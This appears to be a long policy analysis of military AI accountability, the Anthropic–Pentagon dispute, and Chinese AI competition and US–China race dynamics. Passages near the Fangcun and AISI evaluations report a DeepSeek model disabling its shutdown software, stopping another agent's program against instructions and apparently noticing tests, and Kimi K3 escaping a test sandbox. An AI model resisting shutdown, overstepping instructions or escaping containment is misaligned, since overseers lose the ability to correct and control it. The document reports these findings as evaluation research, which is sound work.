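Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state without its consent. The United States has consented to many lawsuits over its employees' negligence, but not to claims that arise in foreign countries or from combat in wartime. The Supreme Court also ruled in 1950 that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service. If a faulty AI model directed an American air strike at the wrong building abroad, neither the residents nor any American soldiers inside could normally sue the government for negligence.

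Even when a lawsuit is possible, the government can withhold evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and three of the dead were civilian engineers. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report, but the government refused to hand it over. In 1953 the Supreme Court sided with the government without reading the report. Decades later the government declassified the report, which described poor maintenance and contained very little about the secret equipment.

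Victims might sue the company that supplied the model, but the company could use the government-contractor defence. The US Supreme Court set out this defence in 1988, in a case about a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not get out of his crashed helicopter. A manufacturer is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that only the manufacturer knew about.

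The defence may fit AI badly, because nobody can write precise specifications for everything a language model will do. It would fit better if an agency had ordered a particular feature, such as a low rate of refusals, and that feature caused the harm. The duty to warn at least gives companies a reason to tell the armed forces about faults.

Classification also deters whistleblowers, because leaking classified information may lead to prison, while leaking a company's secrets may lead to dismissal or a lawsuit. In 2018, a court sentenced Reality Winner, a National Security Agency contractor, to more than five years in prison for leaking a single report. Officials can complain to an inspector general or Congress, but the public may never learn what they said.

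The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used for military or national security purposes, including those built by private companies, such as a targeting system for an army. If someone later uses the same system for ordinary policing, the Act applies. The EU says it excluded these uses because national security is the responsibility of its member states and international law is a better way to regulate weapons. International law forbids attacks on civilians, but an honest mistake is not usually a war crime, and neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court.

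### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If victims cannot hold an army to account, its suppliers might be able to by setting conditions on the sale of their models. Anthropic tried this in its dispute with the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which the two sides agree on, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

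American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later made a version for them called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while these terms were in force. A monitoring tool gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests and Anthropic could not see the scores.

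When the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil in autumn 2025 and insisted on "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also thought existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

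On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

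Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal decision of 3 March was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from certain defence contracts under two laws, and the company challenged it in two courts.

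#### The government's reasons

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors". He also accused the company of wanting to approve military decisions. By his account, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception to one of the restrictions. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company did not object.

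The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, made the argument more broadly, saying that operational control belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected that commanders cannot plan properly if an important supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

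This is a serious argument, because an unelected executive should not decide whether an operation goes ahead. But it applies much better to a phone call in the middle of a battle than to two restrictions the department knew about in advance. Michael's worry about hidden faults is also reasonable, and close to the usual worry about misalignment, but it applies equally to other suppliers' models, which the department wanted to use with fewer restrictions.

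#### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. On 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which makes it hard to believe that he expected sabotage.

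On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law, FASCSA, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers sabotage or unwanted changes by "any person". The majority decided that it does not require bad intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He considered it reasonable to fear that Anthropic would train Claude to refuse work the department thought necessary. The majority also held that the department's failure to follow the required procedures had not affected the result. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that this law required malicious intent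 too, as Steptoe notes.

According to Judge Lin's order, the agency where Claude had refused requests was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Those refusals are therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a war.

Both rulings remain in force. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably grant the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).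 He noted that the court had reversed decisions favouring the government in three major cases since 2018.

#### Can a supplier's terms bind a state?

Anthropic's terms bound the department only while the department agreed to them. Even Judge Lin said it was free to choose another supplier, so winning completely in court would protect Anthropic from punishment but would not stop the department from building autonomous weapons with another company's model. A single company is in a weak position when its competitors will accept the contract it refuses. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions, the department would have had a much harder choice.

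Anthropic also had no way to find out whether the department broke the terms. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a stronger restriction, because it works even when the developer cannot see what the customer is doing. But under the appeals court's reasoning, this ability to build in restrictions allows the government to treat a developer as a supply chain risk.

Refusing can also be expensive. Anthropic told Judge Lin that if the government reinstated all its measures, the company could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, including at least half of what it earned from defence contractors and similar customers. The government did not dispute this. Competitors would presumably consider that risk when deciding whether to insist on their own safety terms.

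### Checks that survive in a war

War makes judges more reluctant to intervene. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, it weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of a court managing military purchases "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But courts sometimes rule against governments at war. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ordered him to give them back.

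Legislatures can withhold money, question officials and sometimes remove a government. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, a debate in the British parliament led Neville Chamberlain to resign as prime minister. During the Second World War, Harry Truman, then a senator, led a committee that discovered that an Ohio factory was selling the armed forces defective aircraft engines, which Army inspectors had approved. A similar committee could find faults in military AI if it had access to classified test results and to people who understood them.

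Inspectors general, who investigate government departments from inside, have such access, but in practice the president can dismiss them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the one at the defence department. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

Allies can have more influence than any of these. Britain and France stopped their invasion of Egypt in 1956 largely because the United States refused to support the pound. Such pressure works only on a country that needs its ally's help, and an ally would find it hard to object to an AI system it did not know about.

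Elections are the slowest check, and wars can delay them. The United States held a presidential election in 1944, but Britain had no general election between 1935 and 1945, and Ukraine has postponed its elections since Russia's invasion in 2022. China has no independent court, newspaper or electorate that can hold the Communist Party to account, though the party can punish a general who uses AI recklessly.

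### Public and private polluters

There is some evidence that governments obey safety rules less well than companies do, even in peacetime. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compares public and private facilities, using records from more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act and about 4,200 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. Because public and private facilities do similar work under the same rules, differences in their records may show the effect of ownership.

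| | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Violations of air pollution rules, power plants and hospitals | 9% more likely |
| High-priority air pollution violations | 20% more likely |
| Health violations by water utilities | 14% more |
| Fines after an air pollution violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely |

Konisky and Teodoro suggest that complying with regulations can be harder for a public body, because it may need voters or politicians to approve higher charges. It can also ask politicians for leniency. Fines have less effect because taxpayers pay them, and a regulator can hardly shut down a city's only water supply.

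The comparison is observational. Cities may own older plants or serve poorer places, and statistical adjustments can account for only some of these differences. The gaps are also fairly small, so the law still appears to constrain publicly owned facilities.

The results apply only partly to armies. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and a higher level of government could inspect and fine them. No higher government can fine a national army, and secrecy makes its violations harder to find. The gap in compliance between armies and companies should therefore be wider than the one between public and private power plants. But AI companies face few rules comparable to the detailed pollution limits on power plants, so companies may behave less responsibly with AI than they do with pollution, which would narrow the gap.

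### Liability for a catastrophe

Liability works best when the harm is serious enough to sue over but small enough for the company to pay for. Shavell's problem arises when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, and after a very large disaster there may be no functioning court and no surviving victims to bring a case.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages when a company causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the risk the company took. The company would then pay for a possible catastrophe in advance, while it still existed and the potential victims were alive.

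A made-up example shows how large these damages would have to be. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion deploys a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the company would lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $100 million. To make up the missing $900 million, a court would have to charge it $90 billion in punitive damages for the $10 million accident.

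The company could afford this, but the damages would be 9,000 times the harm. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the harm. Here that limit would be $90 million, a thousandth of what is needed. Legislators could perhaps change the rules, though the Supreme Court based its limit on the Constitution. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and companies would dispute every figure.

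So a company would be no more accountable than an army after a large enough catastrophe. Companies are easier to hold to account mainly for the smaller accidents that come first. Hugging Face was free to disclose the attack on its computers, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. If the same agents had broken into a foreign network during a secret military operation, the victim might not have known whom to blame, and the officials responsible could have classified the evidence.

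## Competition among Chinese AI developers

In May 2026 DeepSeek permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%. It had little need to do this to undercut American companies, because the US government's evaluators had just found V4-Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek probably faced more competition from other Chinese developers, whose prices were much closer to its own. If these companies are mainly racing one another, an end to China's rivalry with the United States would not stop them.

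### Prices, launches and losses

Some of the main competitors, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), are large technology companies that can fund AI from their other businesses. Others are start-ups, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) argues that market forces drive Chinese AI as much as the state does.

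The price war began in May 2024, when ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later, in June, *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reported that companies were still offering discounts to win market share. In August, *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) described leading developers raising some prices and trying new commercial licences, but this was at best a partial pause in the price war. In September, Zhipu offered a small model, GLM-5.3 Flash, that it said did better than its predecessor at a tenth of the cost.

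Chinese users care so much about price that developers struggle to keep them loyal to one model, according to an analyst in Báo Mới's *Cuộc đua AI Trung Quốc tăng tốc*. This has mixed effects on safety. A company that delays a launch for more tests will quickly lose customers to a cheaper or better model, but it can win them back quickly once it launches, so the delay does less lasting damage than it would in a market where customers stayed with whoever came first.

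Chinese companies are launching models quickly, but it's hard to say how much the pace has increased. Nikkei counted 16 models from ten Chinese companies in September 2026, including image and voice generators but not models adapted from someone else's. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, cites figures from the website BenchLM for language models alone. By that count, eight Chinese companies together launched two in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. The first-quarter figure looks too low, because Zhipu, MiniMax and Ant Group all released models within about a day of one another in February. American companies launched 59 over the same nine months, about 50% more than the Chinese total.

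Those February launches came just before the Chinese New Year holiday, when people have time to try new apps. Alibaba planned to spend $431 million promoting its Qwen app over the holiday, according to Asia Financial's *ByteDance's Viral Video Model Signals China's Increasing Grip on AI*. The holiday's fixed date makes it an awkward deadline for safety testing. But DeepSeek, which had been preparing to release V4 in mid-February, did not do so until April. Whatever caused the delay, the company was still one of China's leading developers afterwards.

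Investors also reward launches. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January, raising $560 million and $620 million, according to Egypt Independent. CNBC's *Zhipu leads rally in Chinese AI stocks* reported that Zhipu's shares rose 30% after its February release and that MiniMax's rose 11%. CNBC could not verify Zhipu's claims about its model's performance, so investors were rewarding the launch before outsiders had checked even how well the model worked.

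Zhipu and MiniMax both need investors' money. In its prospectus, Zhipu reported a loss of 2.36 billion yuan (about $330 million) for the first half of 2025, roughly 12 times its revenue. MiniMax lost $512 million in the first nine months of that year on revenue of $53 million. Accounting charges made up part of these losses, but neither company could have continued for long without new funds. DeepSeek started with money from its founder's hedge fund but has also turned to outside investors. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported in October that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, with Tencent among the backers.

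The companies also compete for staff. Lin describes ByteDance and Tencent offering millions to researchers at rival firms. According to Qian, Chinese developers still pay only about an eighth of what leading American developers pay. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. A company that small has few people to spare for safety tests and may lose them to a competitor.

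### Involution

Chinese officials call this kind of competition "involution" (*neijuan*), a contest that takes more and more effort and money without making anyone more productive. They apply the word to carmakers and solar panel factories as well as to technology companies.

On 13 February 2026 China's market regulator summoned Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance's Douyin and other platforms and told them to stop promotions that prolong price wars, according to Newsit's *Η Κίνα καλεί την Alibaba και άλλες πλατφόρμες να σταματήσουν* (2026). Such price wars are common in online shopping and food delivery. The Russian site vc.ru pointed out that AI companies use the same strategy, since chatbots such as Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek are free. It is unclear whether the regulator had AI models in mind, and DeepSeek made its 75% price cut three months later.

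Officials have had little success even where they were more specific. In January three government agencies summoned electric-car makers and threatened "severe penalties" for excessive competition. By mid-month nearly all of China's ten largest carmakers were offering new discounts or other incentives (The Business Times, *Beijing warns carmakers as price war escalates*, 2026).

Local governments make the problem worse. Lin reports that more than 30 provincial人 governments are backing rival AI companies, often against Beijing's priorities, and that Anhui province justifies the investments in its AI plan by citing competition with other regions. In March 2025, Beijing-based Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. These governments are racing each other without fear of invasion, and they would continue to do so even if China and the United States were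 not rivals.

Even a successful campaign against involution might not make AI safer. Higher prices would leave companies with more money for testing. But the authorities want carmakers to compete on technology instead of price, and AI developers who followed the same advice would try to release more capable models sooner.

### Why companies give their models away

Chinese developers publish their models' weights despite their large losses. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they were following American developers and needed customers to trust them. Publishing the weights cost them revenue but brought them users around the world and a well-known brand. It also suits a company that is short of chips, because customers can run the model on their own computers.

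Many foreign companies have adopted Chinese AI models. American businesses used much more Chinese AI in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended some of its models because of government restrictions, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to models such as GLM and Kimi to save money. Once companies use a model, its developer can charge them for hosting, support or a more powerful version.

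By contrast, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report in November, called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy to make the world dependent, backed by state policy and money. The committee compared it to the spread of cheap telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks later had to remove at great expense. The strategic and commercial explanations could both be true, since a government may well support something that companies already want to do, but the commercial explanation doesn't depend on a state strategy.

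Whatever the motive, a developer that publishes its weights cannot withdraw a faulty model the way OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o. It can only release a better version and ask people to switch. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its publishers eventually took it down, but copies still circulate. Some customers of a faulty model would also have retrained their copies and built products on them, so they might not know that a warning about the original model applied to them.

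Testing before release is more important for an open-weight model than for one that stays on its developer's computers. A race between companies that publish their weights could therefore be more dangerous than an equally fast race between companies that don't.

### What the companies test and publish

When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, the accompanying documents mentioned no safety evaluations. The publication *Transformer* wrote that DeepSeek might have run some without publishing the results, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous. Three months earlier, DeepSeek had published a safety assessment of its R1 model in the supplementary material to a *Nature* paper, though it dealt mainly with harmful answers and jailbreaks.

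Some evidence indicates that DeepSeek's later models are safer. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of a version of V4.1 Flash released on 17 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, this version behaved better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including one in which a model might resort to blackmail. This suggests that DeepSeek had worked on the problem, but it doesn't show that the company had become more open about its own tests.

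Fangcun also found faults much closer to misalignment than the usual harmful answers. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers thought the model sometimes prioritized finishing its work over caution.

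The drop to 2% is encouraging, but it depends on users giving an instruction that most people would think unnecessary. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. Fangcun finished testing on 25 October, when the model had been public for eight days and was already the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

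Western government institutes have focused on evaluating models' hacking abilities. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reports a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the main results.

| | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
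| Average score for exploiting known flaws in the Chrome browser | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave it full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | 17 steps | 28.5 steps | 11 steps |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block any of this work. The American models were more capable, but the institutes had switched off their outer safeguards to see what they could do. Customers normally get those models with the safeguards on, which makes them better protected against misuse than Kimi K3 was.

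Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the model also broke out of one of the British institute's testing environments. Chinese models can therefore have the kind of failure that led OpenAI to pause, although this one did not try to attack other companies' websites, as the American models did in the 2026 break-ins.

Several developers became more careful in the second half of the year. Ding and Anderson describe what they did.

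| Developer | Model | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Did not publish the weights |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced its hacking ability |
| Tencent | Hy4 | Removed some hacking functions before release |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned organisations about weaknesses before publishing the weights |

Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training. It said this lowered the model's score on the company's own hacking test from 90.5% to 81.0%, although the new model still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these results, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. All four precautions mainly guard against criminals misusing a model. Only Alibaba's would help much if the model were misaligned, because Alibaba could still switch it off.

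The Chinese company Zhipu signed an international agreement in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that December. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, gave Zhipu and DeepSeek a D in its safety index and Alibaba a D−, partly because none of them had published a full framework. The American companies Meta and xAI also got a D. The most detailed Chinese framework, which the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory developed with the consultancy Concordia AI, covers loss of control but does not bind the companies.

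### Rules at home

Chinese developers face more compulsory checks before a public launch than American developers. A company must register a generative AI service with the authorities before offering it to the public. The authorities had approved 1,183 services by the end of 2025, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Hundred Model War and the Race That Reshaped Global AI*.

Registration includes a security review that mostly serves to control content. Rules that took effect in November 2025 require at least 96% of the training material a company checks to be safe, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal report by the Kyrgyz news agency 24.KG. Before launch, the company's chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions designed to produce a forbidden answer. Unsafe material includes calls to overthrow the state, violence and discrimination. The refusal test does not check whether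 a chatbot would disable its own shutdown software.

On 14 September 2026, a Chinese government standards body published an updated safety framework warning that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI, and that its development might escape human control (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). But the framework is only guidance, and China dropped a general AI law from its legislative plans in 2025.

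Draft export rules published on 16 October could give the Chinese government more power over the largest open-weight models. Companies would need a licence to send certain technology abroad, including the weights of some models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) quotes a Commerce Ministry spokesperson as saying that one aim was to keep AI "under human control". While the rules are in draft, companies must register such exports in advance.

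The export registration requirement so far looks more like trade control than a safety test. Companies have to state the recipient, destination, purpose and estimated value of what they export, according to Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax both completed registration within a week. Foreigners could still use even the most powerful models over the internet without a licence. The ministry could later require evidence about loss of control before approving a release, and it would already have a list of the companies and models involved.

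The registration system at least shows that fiercely competing companies will test their models before launch when the law requires all of them to do so. DeepSeek and Alibaba also helped write the content rules.

### Telling commercial motives from state ones

Chinese developers also respond to pressures largely unrelated to domestic competition. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026) notes that American limits on chip sales have pushed them to build efficient models and seek more users. Public agencies buy their products, and officials tell them what to build and which chips to use. A small, cheap model may therefore be a response to the price war, a chip shortage or an official campaign to spread AI through the economy.

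| Evidence | If the motive is commercial | If the motive comes from the state |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies change course at different times, depending on their sales and costs | They change course together, soon after an official signal |
| Losses | They drop a project when investors lose patience | They continue because a government covers the losses |
| Customers | They design models for app users, programmers and foreign firms | They design models for ministries and the armed forces |
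| Chips | They buy whatever gives the best value | They buy Chinese chips even when they could get better foreign ones |

Alibaba decided in the spring to keep its best model private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu went on publishing theirs. This suggests a commercial motive, because the other developers should have done the same if the government had ordered it. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* also takes this as a sign that Alibaba's decision was company strategy.

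It is less clear why Moonshot took precautions against hacking. It announced its changes about a week after the government published the draft export rules, but it must have removed the data before training the model, so the draft can't have been the cause. However, officials had been consulting the industry since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Moonshot may have been anticipating the rules, or, like American developers, it may have worried about criminals using its model. Records of when it decided to filter the data, and of what officials had told it by then, would help settle this.

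Losses are limited evidence that a developer is shielded from commercial pressure. Zhipu has survived on money from cities as well as private investors, but OpenAI also relied on outside funding for years. It would be more informative to see whether a city kept supporting a developer that had stopped attracting customers.

On the present evidence, Chinese developers would probably keep racing if the United States stopped being a military threat. Domestic causes can adequately explain the price cuts, holiday launches, share listings and poaching of staff. The end of the threat might change how fast the developers could advance. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress comes from training on the output of American models. If so, Chinese developers depend partly on American companies for their progress, and those companies would still be there in peacetime.

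## How company competition and US–China rivalry strengthen each other

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the story from the New Yorker, adds that one official later decided the claim was just a sales pitch. OpenAI raised the money from Microsoft instead.

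Warnings like this are one way the two races may strengthen each other. They can make an executive's own government more fearful, which may lead it to reward companies for speed or cut off a rival country's supply of chips.

### Companies that warn about China

When the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he said that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government.

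Military suppliers have given similar warnings. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer points out that Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022 and that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. It is hard to know how much the warnings contributed to this increase, because the Pentagon already wanted the technology. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies for help.

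When the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan in early 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found similar language about security or global competition in Anthropic's and Google's comments. One of OpenAI's proposals was to loosen copyright restrictions on training data, which would have helped the company even if China had no AI industry.

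Nvidia and Anthropic both talk about beating China but want opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, while Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell them chips. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent a record $2.2 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent a record $2.1 million, and both lobbied on export controls (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026)).

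Nvidia's efforts seem to have worked. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the administration agreed in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, to let the company sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson complains that the technology industry's political power has undermined export controls more generally, although he invests in Nvidia.

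Companies clearly invoke China to get what they want. There is much less evidence that they have made the government more hostile to China. Lobbying visibly affected the H200 decision, and that decision made policy less hostile.

### Contracts and political protection

The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models rewards speed, but Pentagon money matters little to the largest developers. Each contract the Pentagon awarded in July 2025 was worth at most about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026. Defence work matters much more to a specialist such as Palantir.

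Political protection may be worth more. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. In October the government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing supply chain and data security risks (Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026)). The order also protected American companies from a cheap competitor.

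Companies can use rivalry with China to argue against rules that might slow them down. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws it considered burdensome, and presented this as a way to keep America's lead over China. If such arguments succeed, companies face fewer limits on how quickly they release models, and faster American releases may give China more reason to speed up its own.

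### Export controls

The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls have hurt Chinese developers. In a debate covered by IT Brief UK, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's head as saying that "money has never been the problem" but that the bans on advanced chips were. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China more expensive and less certain. Chinese companies adapted partly by using chips that complied with the rules and by improving their software.

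Phenomenal World (2025) suggests that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to prove because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have progressed with all the chips they wanted. There is better evidence that the controls created demand for Chinese chips. The Australian university UTS (2025) described Huawei's Ascend 910C as a home-grown alternative that would appeal especially to countries excluded from Western technology.

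Switching to domestic chips can slow a developer down. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical problems had delayed the model. A developer short of good chips has less computing power to spare for safety tests.

Export controls may increase mistrust more than they speed up AI development. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. A Chinese government that expects more restrictions also has a stronger reason to want capable domestic developers soon.

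### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek and back

The sequence of events from ChatGPT to DeepSeek's R1 model shows how the two races can interact, although some of the links are weak.

| Date | Event | Evidence that earlier events caused it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Starting point |
| October 2023 | Washington tightens its chip controls | Mixed, because the original controls came before ChatGPT |
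| Spring 2024 | Beijing presses technology executives to catch up | Fairly strong |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Weak for government pressure, strong for OpenAI's example |
| Late January 2025 | American developers respond to R1 | Strong |
| February 2025 | Xi Jinping meets DeepSeek's founder and other executives | Strong |

Beijing first reacted to ChatGPT with caution, restricting deepfakes and then introducing chatbot rules that at one point required companies to prepare as many as 70,000 test questions for each model. Chinese executives lobbied for lighter rules. Meanwhile, American models kept improving, and many Chinese companies relied on Meta's free Llama models.

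In the spring of 2024, Chinese officials began pressing executives to build better Chinese models. One leading AI company received calls from ten government agencies in a single month, according to *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Regulators simplified the approval process and let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data. Local governments offered cheap computing power. The report is good evidence that fear of falling behind can lead a government to relax its checks, although it relies largely on unnamed sources and the checks dealt mostly with censorship.

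Government pressure probably had little to do with R1, because DeepSeek had funding from its founder and had not benefited much from state support. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, suggest that a more direct cause was OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024, which showed that a model could do much better if it spent longer reasoning before it answered. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the idea worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

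American developers also reacted to R1 without waiting for their government. A week after its release, Altman promised to "pull up some releases". OpenAI launched o3-mini four days later, though Altman had already said it was coming around then. Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had achieved its results.

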